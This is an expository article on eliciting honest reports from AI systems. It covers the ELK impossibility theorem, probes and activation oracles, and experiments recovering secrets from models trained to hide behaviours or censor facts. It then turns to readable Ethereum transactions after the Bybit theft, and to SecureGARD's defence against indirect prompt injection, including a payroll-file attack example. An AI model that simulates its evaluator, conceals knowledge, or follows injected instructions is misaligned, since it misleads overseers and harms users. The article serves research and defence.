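*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables in which arrows show what influences what. The variables include chance events, the agent's decisions, and the utilities that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

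In the paper's main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone may also ask it about sunshine, *Y*, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make a good guess. But the developers can't see it either, so the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to the reward.

An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is **honest** if it is the value that the agent considers most probable. With Pr_A for the agent's own probabilities and *o* for what it observes, the answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *ŷ*,

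Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*)

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. He might trust a mistaken linesman, or overrule a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes.

An agent is **robustly capable** if it acts optimally no matter how the probabilities in its environment change. For example, a robustly capable weather reporter that knows its wind gauge is stuck on "no wind" ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements and the usual wind conditions. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, a capable enough agent whose observations determine the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. So developers who can check the answers can reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

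The impossibility theorem concerns the answers they can't check. It assumes that:

- The evaluator rewards any answer that matches her own best guess.
- She is never wrong during training, but would be wrong in some situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

Then training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

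The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. During training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that always pursues agreement performs perfectly. That agent will also agree with the evaluator when she is wrong. Because the method does not favor an agent that pursues truth over one that pursues agreement, it may produce either.

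### What "certain" leaves open

The paper concludes that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either.

The theorem therefore doesn't give the probability of getting an honest agent. It would still apply to a method that produced one 999 times out of 1,000, if the developers couldn't rule out the other outcome. Actual training methods also favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well, and this might make honesty more likely. But it would be hard to find out whether it does, because the two agents give the same answers to every question that the developers can grade.

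The paper also assumes that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment and that each question names one of them, which sets aside ontology mismatch. This assumption strengthens the impossibility result, because honesty isn't certain even when the agent and the developers share all their concepts. But it limits the encouraging result about truth and honesty. If an agent's model has no counterpart to "recovered" or "consented", the definition of honesty doesn't apply, and the paper doesn't say what an honest answer would be.

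The definition is also rather weak for a pharmacy. Under this definition, an agent that thinks there is a 40% chance that a parcel is missing can tell the manager that the parcel arrived and still be honest, even though the manager would probably want to know about the 40% chance.

### Would a guaranteed method prove too much?

The theorem is about training by feedback. A separate argument challenges any automatic method of ontology identification that comes with a guarantee, including methods that inspect the agent's internals.

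Suppose a method learns from a set *E* of easy cases that people can answer perfectly, and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and answers "yes" in at least one case outside *E*. Because the new "yes" answers are certain to be right, one can add those cases to *E* and run the method again, perhaps with a new predictor. One can also combine the reporters into one that answers "yes" whenever any of them does, and its "yes" answers will always be right too. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process can continue until *E* contains every case.

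That would mean a small set of plain factual answers could determine how people's concepts extend to situations they have never imagined. If an operation turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem healthy but would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would still suit its owner. To answer "Is the dog healthy?" and "Is the diamond in the vault?" as their owners would want, the reporter needs information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, which the training data doesn't include.

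One reply is that the argument assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that every case has a correct answer, since those answers would already include the missing information about values. A related reply is that the argument starts with only the cases that have a clear answer and later adds others, arguably including the mirror-image dog. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous", and the AI could then choose plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe.

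Recognising an ambiguous case may itself depend on values, which is a problem for this last suggestion. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog was an easy case. The reporter would have to know that reflecting a dog, unlike rotating it, is risky. Still, there may be many cases that people can't check but that clearly fall under the concept, and the process could cover those and stop there.

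The guarantee is also much stronger than it looks. Each round adds only "yes" cases, so every "no" example must come from the original easy set. Mistakes also accumulate. If each of 100 reporters had an independent 1% chance of giving a false "yes" somewhere, the combined reporter would have a 63% chance of giving at least one. Nobody has turned the argument into a formal impossibility proof or shown that the process would reach every case. The argument seems to count against promises of perfect answers without limit, and much less against a method that is usually right about parcels.

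### Preferring simpler reporters

If the data can't separate the two reporters, developers could try to make training favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties on the reporter:

| Penalise a reporter that | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is complex | The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason | In a very large predictor, translating one concept could be more complex still |
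| Takes a lot of computation | The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
| Relies on late steps, such as the final footage | The predictor works out the theft before it works out what the camera shows | The predictor may establish early on that people won't notice a theft |
| Works with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | The human simulator could check for one predictor and give nonsense with any other |
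| Is inconsistent across similar cases | The human simulator reports tampering only where people can see it | It could learn to keep its stories consistent |

In the third row, the thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond later, and only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A penalty on late steps would reward the reporter for answering "yes" immediately.

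Christiano and colleagues thought the penalties on computation were among the more promising, especially when combined with consistency checks. Language models may make the complexity penalty less useful, though. A model trained on human writing can already predict fairly well what people would conclude from given evidence, so a reporter built on top of it could simulate a person with little added complexity. The same training also teaches it words for diamonds and deliveries, which makes direct translation simpler too. It is hard to tell in advance whether simulating a person or translating directly would be simpler.

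### Describing the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to break the tie by adding a written description of the evaluator and her weaknesses to each training example. Once the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. A pharmacy could label some of the agent's training answers as graded by someone who saw only the order's status, and others as graded by someone who phoned the patient. It would then ask the trained agent for the answer that an evaluator with all the facts would approve.

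In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political answers with four different slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its slant. When given the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training, the model answered pairs of opposing prompts even-handedly 64.8% of the time. A model trained without labels scored 49.8%, and one trained with shuffled labels scored 49.4%. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels undid just under half of the drop caused by the biased data. Harris and colleagues caution that the model that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training data.

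In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to judge whether it was correct. Training rewarded agreement with the user by a varying amount, *s*, which the label described. When the label described an evaluator who gave no credit for mere agreement, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, six of which learned to follow the label and three of which didn't.

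This is a much easier problem than ELK. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing it out and *s* for agreeing, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. Whenever *s* was below 1, telling the truth already received the higher reward. The model had to extend a rule it had seen rewarded, on sums that anyone can check. In ELK's missing diamond case, no training label describes an evaluator who could see through the tampering. If asked to satisfy an evaluator with all the facts, the agent might report what it knows, or it might simulate an unusually careful person who is still wrong about the camera.

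### Reading the answer from the model's internals

Developers can also look inside the model. The impossibility theorem then no longer applies, because they aren't relying on behaviour alone. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Mallen and colleagues with "quirky" models, which made systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could often recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.

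Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, are more flexible. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four of them on models with a secret word. All four were right more often than the one time in twenty expected from guessing without the activations. Their confidence was a modest guide to which answers to trust, scoring above 0.66 for ranking correct answers over incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on the activations of a secret-keeping model can leave it unable to detect that secret.

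Probes and oracles are also reporters, so they have part of the same problem. Suppose developers train a probe on vault footage that people could label. The predictor's representations of "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" both match every label, so the probe could learn either. Even a probe that learns the first has to keep working after the model's next round of training.

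### Experiments with models that withhold what they know

Several recent experiments test how much investigators can recover from a model that conceals something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026) used Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests.

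| Experiment | What the investigators had to find | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | A secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender | A small auditor model that sees one prompt and one reply | Over 90% success for the instruction and the gender; little success for the word |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Which of 14 behaviours a model has, with ten guesses | 35.5% with ordinary conversation | 58.0% |
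| Casademunt and colleagues | Over 1,500 facts, from 90 questions | 26% of the facts across ten replies, for one model | 73% |

The best methods in the first two experiments needed no access to the model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues had the most success when they wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as an announcement that its secret is about to follow, and let the model continue. Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. One reason may be that a model can refuse a direct question without the secret appearing in its activations. In an earlier draft, these tools had seemed unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the training data contained too little unrelated conversation.

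In AuditBench, the most useful tool had a second model write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The results also depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had stronger training against confessing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that work on implanted behaviours will work on natural ones.

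The censored models are more natural in this respect. The 73% comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking after extra training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. None of that training included the censored facts, so the model must already have known them. Training on ordinary conversations also helped, though less, which suggests that some of these methods disrupt the habit of hiding things rather than make the model more honest.

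Casademunt and colleagues also showed the models their own answers as if another model had written them. The models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. But when asked directly whether its last answer contained errors, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones. So the wording of the question may matter a good deal, and a manager might learn more by asking an agent to review an anonymous colleague's delivery report than by asking it about its own. None of the methods removed every falsehood.

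In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answer and could state it in ordinary words, since otherwise they couldn't have scored the results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models often withhold knowledge that investigators can recover, but weak evidence about cases that no person can check or concepts that the model represents in its own way.

A pharmacy could run a test somewhat closer to ELK by training an agent to answer "Does the patient have her tablets?" using only orders that the manager graded from the database, and holding back a few hundred that someone had checked by phone. The informative held-back orders would be those wrongly marked as delivered where the agent had evidence of the error, such as the van's location. An agent that had learned to simulate the manager would answer "yes" to these. If it answered "no", the manager would have some reason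 to trust it on orders that nobody had phoned about, though it might only have learned to simulate someone who also tracks the van.

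## Human-readable meanings for transactions

People can write the translation in advance and have software apply it to each action before it happens, instead of relying on an agent's own account of what it did. Ethereum developers are doing this with a standard called clear signing. They have a strong reason to get the translation right because Ethereum transactions can move large sums and are very hard to reverse.

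Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers keep synchronized. It records balances and stores programs called smart contracts, each at its own address. To use a contract, a user sends a transaction that calls one of its functions, such as `transfer`, with arguments such as a recipient and an amount. The user's wallet, an app or small device that holds their secret key, must first sign the transaction. The transaction is a string of bytes, and wallets have often displayed little more than those bytes. Approving a transaction without being able to read it is called blind signing.

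### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from its offline reserves to the wallet it used for daily payments. The reserves were held in a contract that released funds only after several people signed. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the signers' screens showed the transfer they expected because attackers had tampered with the web page. But the data sent to their signing devices was for a different operation, which replaced the code controlling the reserves with the attackers' code. About 400,000 ETH, Ethereum's currency, then left the reserves.

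The loss came to $1.5 billion, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). The theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026.

Nobody stole the signers' keys. The signatures were genuine, so the contract worked as written and counted them as approval. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal from soon after the theft, points out that the signing devices displayed the data correctly but people couldn't read it.

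Individual users have the same problem on a smaller scale. Four Pillars cites a report that phishing attacks drained about $83.85 million from 106,106 victims' wallets in 2025, or roughly $790 each. In one common type, the victim signs what she thinks is a website login, but her signature lets the attacker withdraw her tokens.

### From 1000000 to 1 USDC

Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, define a file that describes a contract's functions in terms a person can read. They call it a descriptor. It is separate from the contract, so developers can write one for a contract that is already in use. It has three main sections:

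| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| `context` | The chains and contract addresses that the descriptor applies to |
| `metadata` | The project's name and website, and constants such as the meanings of numerical codes |
| `display` | A label for each function and a format for each of its arguments |

Suppose someone sends USDC, a token worth about a dollar, and the transaction contains the number 1000000. A wallet that supports the standard would go through these steps:

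1. It checks that the transaction's chain and destination match the descriptor's `context`.
2. It reads the first four bytes of the call, which identify the function. To find the matching entry in `display`, it hashes each function's name and argument types, such as `transfer(address,uint256)`, and compares the first four bytes of the result.
3. It splits the rest of the call into two arguments, `to` and `value`.
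4. The descriptor marks `value` as a token amount, so the wallet looks up the token's ticker and number of decimals. USDC has six decimals, so it displays 1000000 / 10⁶ = 1 USDC.
5. It replaces the address in `to` with a name if it has a trusted source for one.

The person then sees "Send", "1 USDC" and the recipient. She could not have worked out the amount from 1000000 alone, because with a token that has 18 decimals, such as WETH (a tradable form of ETH), the same number would be a trillionth of a token.

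The standard itself contains a mistake of this kind. One example displays 1000000 as "1 DAI", as if DAI had six decimals. It has 18, so the example overstates the amount by a factor of a trillion. The mistake is easy to make and hard to notice, though it probably does no harm here because real wallets look up the decimals elsewhere.

Descriptors can also sort numbers into categories. On Ethereum, a person can approve a contract to spend her tokens up to some limit. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* explains how the descriptor for USDT, another dollar token, displays this limit as "Unlimited" if the raw number is at least 2²⁵⁵. A limit of a trillion USDT is far below this, so the wallet would display it as an ordinary amount, even though it would let the contract take all her USDT. A different author might have set the cut-off much lower.

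The format can't run arbitrary programs, because wallets need to be small and isolated. Sourcify, which maintains a public collection of contracts' source code, therefore warns that the format can't cover everything, but guesses that it might cover "99% of cases".

### What the screen leaves out

If the descriptor is accurate, the wallet can show which function a transaction calls, on which contract and with which arguments. The wallet works from the data it is about to sign, so a tampered web page can't change that description. But malware on the same computer might change what a wallet app displays. Four Pillars therefore emphasizes separate signing devices most. It argues that the signers could have stopped the Bybit theft if their devices had shown that the operation would replace the contract's code and they had checked.

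The wallet can't tell what a function does from its name. As one reader of the enforceable-descriptions proposal notes, a function named `swap` that takes two numbers might exchange the first asset for the second or the second for the first, and it might do something else as well. Somebody has to supply the meaning, and Castillo and colleagues expect it to be the app's developers, who know the contract best but can make mistakes or lie. *ERC-8176*, a related proposal, gives the example of a technically valid descriptor that hides the amount of an approval.

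A description can also be true and leave out the part that matters. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial on Ethereum's website, describes a swap with these fields (the raw values follow from its example):

| Argument | Raw value | Display |
|---|---|---|
| `amountIn` | 1000000000 | Send: 1,000 USDC |
| `amountOutMin` | 420000000000000000 | Receive minimum: 0.42 WETH |
| `to` | An address | Recipient: the address, or a name for it |
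| `deadline` | 1767225600 | Expires: 1 January 2026, 00:00 |

The tutorial also gives a one-sentence version, "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". The sentence doesn't mention the recipient, so it would be the same if the WETH went to a thief. The standard allows a wallet to show the sentence first, but recommends that it also display the separate fields or make them easy to reach. A person who reads only the sentence would have no reason to look for them.

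Some of the information, such as a token's ticker, comes from outside the descriptor. The token's own contract supplies the ticker, so a worthless token can use "USDT". Castillo and colleagues recommend that wallets keep lists of well-known tokens and warn about any others.

A wallet could instead simulate the transaction and show how the user's balances would change. This doesn't depend on anyone's description, but Ledger, a maker of signing devices, notes that it leaves out context. A legitimate transfer to another blockchain, for example, can look like a total loss. Balances and prices can also change between the simulation and the transaction. Simulations and descriptors tend to fail for different reasons, so using both seems better than choosing one.

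### When the code at an address changes

Developers can't normally edit a contract's code once it is on Ethereum, so many projects use a proxy. A proxy is a contract with a fixed address that passes each call to a second contract, called the implementation. To upgrade, the developers point the proxy at a new implementation, and users keep using the same address.

For these contracts, Castillo and colleagues recommend binding the descriptor to the proxy's address. If an upgrade changes the functions' names or arguments, the developers should update the descriptor.

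An upgrade can change what a contract's function does without changing its name or arguments. Suppose `withdraw` used to return a person's whole deposit and now keeps a tenth as a fee. The address and the first four bytes of the call would still match, so the wallet would display the old description. QuickNode's *What is ERC-7730?* also warns that an outdated descriptor can still produce a clean-looking screen.

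Binding the descriptor to the implementation would avoid this, because a new implementation has a new address and the old descriptor would no longer match. The wallet would then have to find out which implementation the proxy currently uses, which is harder for a device that is never online. Sourcify reports that the standard attaches descriptors to implementations, but the standard's text does so only in some cases, such as when thousands of users have their own copy of the same wallet contract.

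In the Bybit theft, the code behind the reserves' address changed while the address stayed the same. A descriptor bound only to that address would have kept matching it and describing code that no longer ran.

### Who checks the descriptions

Developers submit descriptors to a public GitHub registry hosted by the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Automated checks compare each descriptor with the contract's published interface. Developers must also provide a test transaction for every function they describe, along with the text a wallet should display. But they write both the descriptor and the expected text, so these tests only confirm that the software displays what they intended, and will pass even if they have misdescribed the function.

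The registry's maintainers screen submissions for malicious entries, but the tutorial states that inclusion "does not imply audit or endorsement". Clear Signing's *Implement ERC-7730* warns that the registry can contain malicious entries "by design". Wallets have to select which entries to display.

ERC-8176 is meant to help them decide by letting a reviewer publish an attestation, a signed statement that a descriptor faithfully represents its contract. In the original draft, the signature covers a hash of the descriptor's contents, so changing even one label invalidates it. Each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust and should check whether they have revoked their attestations. The security firm Cyfrin published the first attestations.

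An attestation covers a contract only as it was when the reviewer examined it. In the discussion of ERC-8176, one contributor objected that reviewers would have to monitor every contract indefinitely in case its meaning changed. He proposed that the descriptor identify the stored data that its meaning depends on, such as the address of the current implementation. A reviewer would check this part of the descriptor once, and wallets would then check whether the data had changed. In effect, the descriptor would include one of its domain assumptions in a form that a machine can test.

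A contributor to the discussion of *EIP-7730* asked for a separate status for descriptors that reviewers had removed as malicious. Otherwise, a known scam could look the same to the user as a new contract that nobody had reviewed. Another participant wanted wallets to distinguish "published by the project" from "verified", because developers can attest to their own descriptors.

Four Pillars notes that, in practice, nobody has a clear incentive to write attestations. Projects at least gain their users' trust by maintaining their descriptors, but they have to update them after every relevant upgrade.

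### Launch and coverage

Ledger started the work on clear signing and handed stewardship of the standard to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026 (Ledger, 2026). The Foundation launched it the same day with a group of wallet developers and security firms. *Clear Signing*, the announcement (Bruikman, 2026), cites the Bybit theft and describes approval as the last line of defence, which fails when people can't understand what they are approving.

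On 7 May, just before the launch, the registry had 346 descriptors from 44 projects, according to Four Pillars, far fewer than the millions of contracts that Sourcify hopes the standard will eventually cover. The share of transactions covered is probably much higher than the share of contracts, because the projects include some of the most heavily used, such as Uniswap, Aave, Tether and Circle, and one descriptor can cover many functions on several chains. One of Clear Signing's measures of success is the percentage of all contract calls that wallets can display this way, which would be more informative than the number of descriptors.

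Coverage also depends on wallet support. Sourcify lists live implementations by Ledger, Trezor and Ambire, among others, but advanced features may not work on every signing device. The standard was still officially a draft in November 2026. If there is no descriptor for a contract, or the wallet doesn't accept it, the user may see only "Unknown function" and the raw values.

### Having the contract enforce the description

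Even an accurate descriptor only helps if the wallet displays it. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* proposes that the contract should check the description too. The contract would include a decoder, *D*, which turns any message *m* into a description, *D*(*m*). It would then work like this:

1. The web page sends the wallet a message *m* and a description *d*.
2. The user reads *d* and signs the two together.
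3. The contract receives *m* and the signature, and works out *D*(*m*) for itself.
4. It accepts the transaction only if the signature is valid for *m* together with *D*(*m*).

If the web page supplied a false description, *d* would differ from *D*(*m*) and the contract would reject the signature. The Bybit signers would either have seen an alarming description and refused to sign, or seen a harmless one and had their signatures rejected by the contract. The description doesn't need to be sent to Ethereum, because the contract can reconstruct it.

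This has several drawbacks. The contract has to do extra work for every transaction, which may be too expensive on Ethereum's main chain. Each project has to build its own decoder into its contracts, whereas descriptors also work with existing contracts. Users might also have to sign twice, once for the application and once for Ethereum.

A reader asked what would stop criminals from creating a malicious contract with the same descriptions as a real one. The proposal doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the user already trusts the contract. It guarantees that the description she signed matches the decoder's output, but the decoder can be wrong in the same ways as a descriptor. If the decoder's author swapped the two tokens in a description, the contract would enforce the incorrect description.

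Another approach is to check the result of the transaction. Ethereum Foundation (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't always guarantee the result the user wanted, and describes exploring "transaction assertions" alongside clear signing. A draft proposal (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 2025) would let a contract inspect every change to balances, stored data and code at the end of a transaction, and undo the transaction if a condition isn't met. In the swap example, a condition could be that the user's address gains at least 0.42 WETH. This would catch a wrong recipient regardless of what the description omitted. But someone has to write the conditions, and if they come from the web page, the user needs a readable version of them too.

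### From a readable call to what people want

Clear signing covers only the first step in the refill example, from call to record, and not the later steps to event and outcome. For some purposes, that is nearly enough. A USDC balance is itself a ledger entry, and nothing has to be physically delivered, so someone who wants to move tokens between her own accounts gets almost exactly what the screen describes.

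For most purchases it covers much less. Suppose the patient pays for her refill with 30 USDC, and her wallet correctly displays the amount and the recipient's address. She still has to assume that the address belongs to the pharmacy and that the pharmacy will treat the transfer as payment for her order. The refill also depends on everything it did before, from the right prescription to a courier who finds her door. A descriptor for USDC can't include any of this, because USDC's developers don't know what people are buying with it.

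Clear signing also doesn't establish whether the person wants the transaction. Normally she decides that when she reads the screen, but software is starting to make the decision for her. The tutorial describes its one-sentence summaries as readable "by humans and agents alike", and the standard provides for machine use. *ERC-8273*, a proposal about AI agents on Ethereum, notes that a credential identifying an address as an agent does not show whether a particular operation is authorised. The proposal would require a separate attestation for each operation. An agent could compare a description such as "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH" with its instructions more easily than it could compare raw bytes, but it would still have to judge whether the swap was what its user meant.

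Automated signing already happens on a large scale without AI. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the exchange's own systems signed the thieves' transactions. Exchanges keep some funds in wallets that pay out without human approval so that customers can withdraw quickly. A readable screen would not have helped, because no person was reviewing the transactions. Software could use the same descriptors to enforce limits, such as how much USDC may leave in an hour. But to distinguish theft from a surge in legitimate withdrawals, it would also need to check whether customers had requested the money.

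## Keeping a translation correct as tools and models change

An ERC-7730 descriptor is correct for the code its reviewer read, but it can become false when developers change that code. Any translation can similarly become false, including the specification and seven assumptions for the metformin refill. Four kinds of change can cause this, and some are much easier to notice than others.

### Four ways to go out of date

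| What changes | Pharmacy example | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's interface | A new version of the refill tool counts `quantity` in packs instead of tablets | The call has the right form and the tool accepts it |
| The meaning of a record | The courier starts using lockers, and its system reports a handover when a parcel goes into one | Every field, status and function |
| The surrounding institution | Under a new rule, a refill request counts only if the patient has confirmed it that week | The tool accepts the request, which then sits in the queue |
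| The agent's own model | The developers switch to a newer language model, which treats "I'm at my sister's this week" as small talk | The tools, the records and the rules |

Many interface changes cause an error. If developers rename the refill function, the agent's next call fails and somebody looks into it. A change of units between tablets and packs is more dangerous because 60 is a valid number of either, so the call raises no error. The confirmation rule changes what counts as an order, so the agent makes the same call as before but no pharmacist fills the bottle.

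Every automatic test can still pass after the lockers open. Suppose the pharmacy's tests check the format of each record, replay a thousand past orders against stored answers, and confirm that the agent never sets "delivered" before the courier's system reports a handover. The agent passes them all on the day the lockers open, but the patient's parcel is in a locker at the supermarket and she has run out of tablets. The false assumption is K7, that the courier's system reports a handover only if the patient has the parcel. The people who wrote the tests took K7 for granted.

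Phoning patients would reveal the problem. If 10% of "delivered" orders now fail to reach the patient in time, calls to 29 random patients have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But if the normal failure rate is 1%, the same 29 calls would find a failure about a quarter of the time even when nothing had changed. Waiting for two failures before investigating would cut these false alarms to about 3%, but would miss the rise to 10% about a fifth of the time.

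### Rules about actions instead of tools

Developers can limit the damage from interface changes by writing rules about actions in general and connecting each tool to those rules separately. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind and a procedure for revising its rules. The system is designed to defend agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or tool result that the agent will read.

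SecureGARD first assigns each tool call to a general class of action. The refill functions of two different suppliers could both become "request a refill", for example. Four relations then connect actions to states:

| Relation | Meaning | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | The state must hold before the action | Requesting a refill requires an active prescription |
| Establishes | The action makes the state true if it succeeds | Requesting a refill establishes a queued order |
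| Invalidates | The action makes the state false or unusable if it succeeds | Stopping a drug invalidates its active prescription |
| Observes | The action's result can show whether the state holds | Looking up a prescription observes whether it is active |

The rules stay fixed while the agent works, and a separate store holds the facts that the system has verified during the current task. For a proposed action *x*, the missing requirements are

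*M* = Req(*x*) \ State

where Req(*x*) is the set of states that *x* requires, State is the set of verified states, and the backslash means "without". An action is forbidden if it goes beyond what the user's request authorises. Otherwise it is ready if *M* is empty and waiting if it isn't.

While an action waits, the agent can look for the missing fact. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an attacker sends an email with a false address labeled as verified. Sending a file requires a verified recipient, and an email can't verify one, so the action waits. The agent looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address. SecureGARD then forbids the original call.

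If the pharmacy changes supplier, its developers only have to connect the new tool to the existing rules. They can still do this wrong, for instance by treating a number of packs as a number of tablets. Xiong and colleagues measured completed tasks and successful attacks, not how often calls were classified correctly.

### Revising the rules

The revision procedure runs offline, before anyone deploys the agent:

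1. The system discards failures due to poor planning, broken tools or unreliable observations. It keeps those that suggest a missing or incorrect rule.
2. A language model proposes new rules from summaries of the remaining evidence. It can use only the four relations and a fixed vocabulary of actions and states.
3. Each proposal goes through four checks. It must correct the failures that prompted it, with support from several independent tasks. It must not contradict the other rules. Every conclusion on a protected list must still follow. Finally, it must fit evidence held out for validation, which can veto a rule but not support one.
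4. The system picks the smallest revision that passes and freezes the rules.

To pass the evidence check for adding "sending an email requires a verified recipient", the system needs cases where the action stalled without a verified recipient and cases where it went ahead with one. The order of events alone is not enough evidence.

This procedure is better suited to filling gaps in the rules than to detecting changes in the world. The lockers would cause three problems. The system might treat the courier's misleading handover reports as unreliable observations and discard them in the first step. The vocabulary has no state for "parcel in a locker", and the language model can't add one. If the pharmacy had put "a reported handover means the patient has her parcel" on the protected list, the preservation check would also reject the necessary revision. A person would have to change the vocabulary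 and the protected list first.

### What a 0% attack rate measures

Xiong and colleagues developed the rules on 40% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with workspace, banking, Slack and travel tasks. They kept 10% for validation and tested on the rest. They then applied the rules unchanged to the prompt-injection part of a second benchmark, ASB, and to AgentDyn, which has changing environments and unfamiliar tools.

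The table gives their results with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, as percentages. Each cell lists AgentDojo, ASB and AgentDyn in that order, and a dash means no result is available.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 / 23.7 / 73.3 | 69.9 / 14.8 / 69.6 | 2.8 / 10.5 / 2.2 |
| Tool Filter (fewer tools) | 53.1 / – / 0.0 | 49.5 / – / 0.2 | 0.8 / – / 0.0 |
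| Progent (programmable permissions) | 67.3 / 20.0 / 15.0 | 68.8 / 12.0 / 17.9 | 2.5 / 0.5 / 0.2 |
| DRIFT (changing rules and isolation of injected text) | 65.7 / 29.3 / 11.7 | 64.5 / 16.5 / 15.5 | 0.4 / 2.3 / 0.0 |
| CaMeL (control of information flow) | 29.1 / – / 0.0 | 30.8 / – / 0.0 | 0.0 / – / 0.0 |
| SecureGARD | 61.4 / 35.3 / 26.7 | 69.8 / 22.3 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD on any benchmark, even with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model against which 27.3% to 50.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence. SecureGARD also completed more tasks under attack than DRIFT in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

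SecureGARD's reduction in normal task completion is clearest on AgentDyn, the benchmark closest to a setting where tools change. With Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD cut completion from 73.3% to 26.7% to stop attacks that had succeeded only 2.2% of the time. The tradeoff was much better with GPT-4o-mini, because completion fell from 46.7% to 20.0% but attacks had been succeeding half the time.

To find out which parts of the system matter, Xiong and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

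- Without the shared classes of action, normal completion fell by 34.1 percentage points and completion under attack by 29.3.
- Without reasoning about states, completion under attack fell by 10.7 points and 0.21% of attacks succeeded, which is one attack in 477.
- Without the option to wait and recover, normal completion fell by 8.3 points and completion under attack by 9.8, but still no attack succeeded.
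- Without the rule that actions which change something must serve the user's goal, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, or about eight.

The revision procedure seems to have helped too. On ASB, the initial rules let through 4.3% of attacks against GPT-4o-mini. With 24 learned rules added, no attacks succeeded, while normal task completion fell from 36.5% to 34.8%. The revision preserved all six protected behaviours.

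The 0% is less reassuring given what happened in the 477 attacked AgentDojo runs. In 421 of them, an earlier stage altered at least one tool result before the agent saw it. The agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's aim in 38 runs. Some runs contained several such proposals, so the outcomes overlap: the rules blocked or delayed an action in 13 runs, and the agent carried one out in 26. None of these actions completed the attack, and only a completed attack counts as a success.

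Zero successes in 477 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Three more random seeds brought the total to 1,908 runs without a success, but these repeated the same attacks. The attacks came with the benchmarks, so they were not designed to defeat SecureGARD. Xiong and colleagues caution that the result is not an absolute guarantee.

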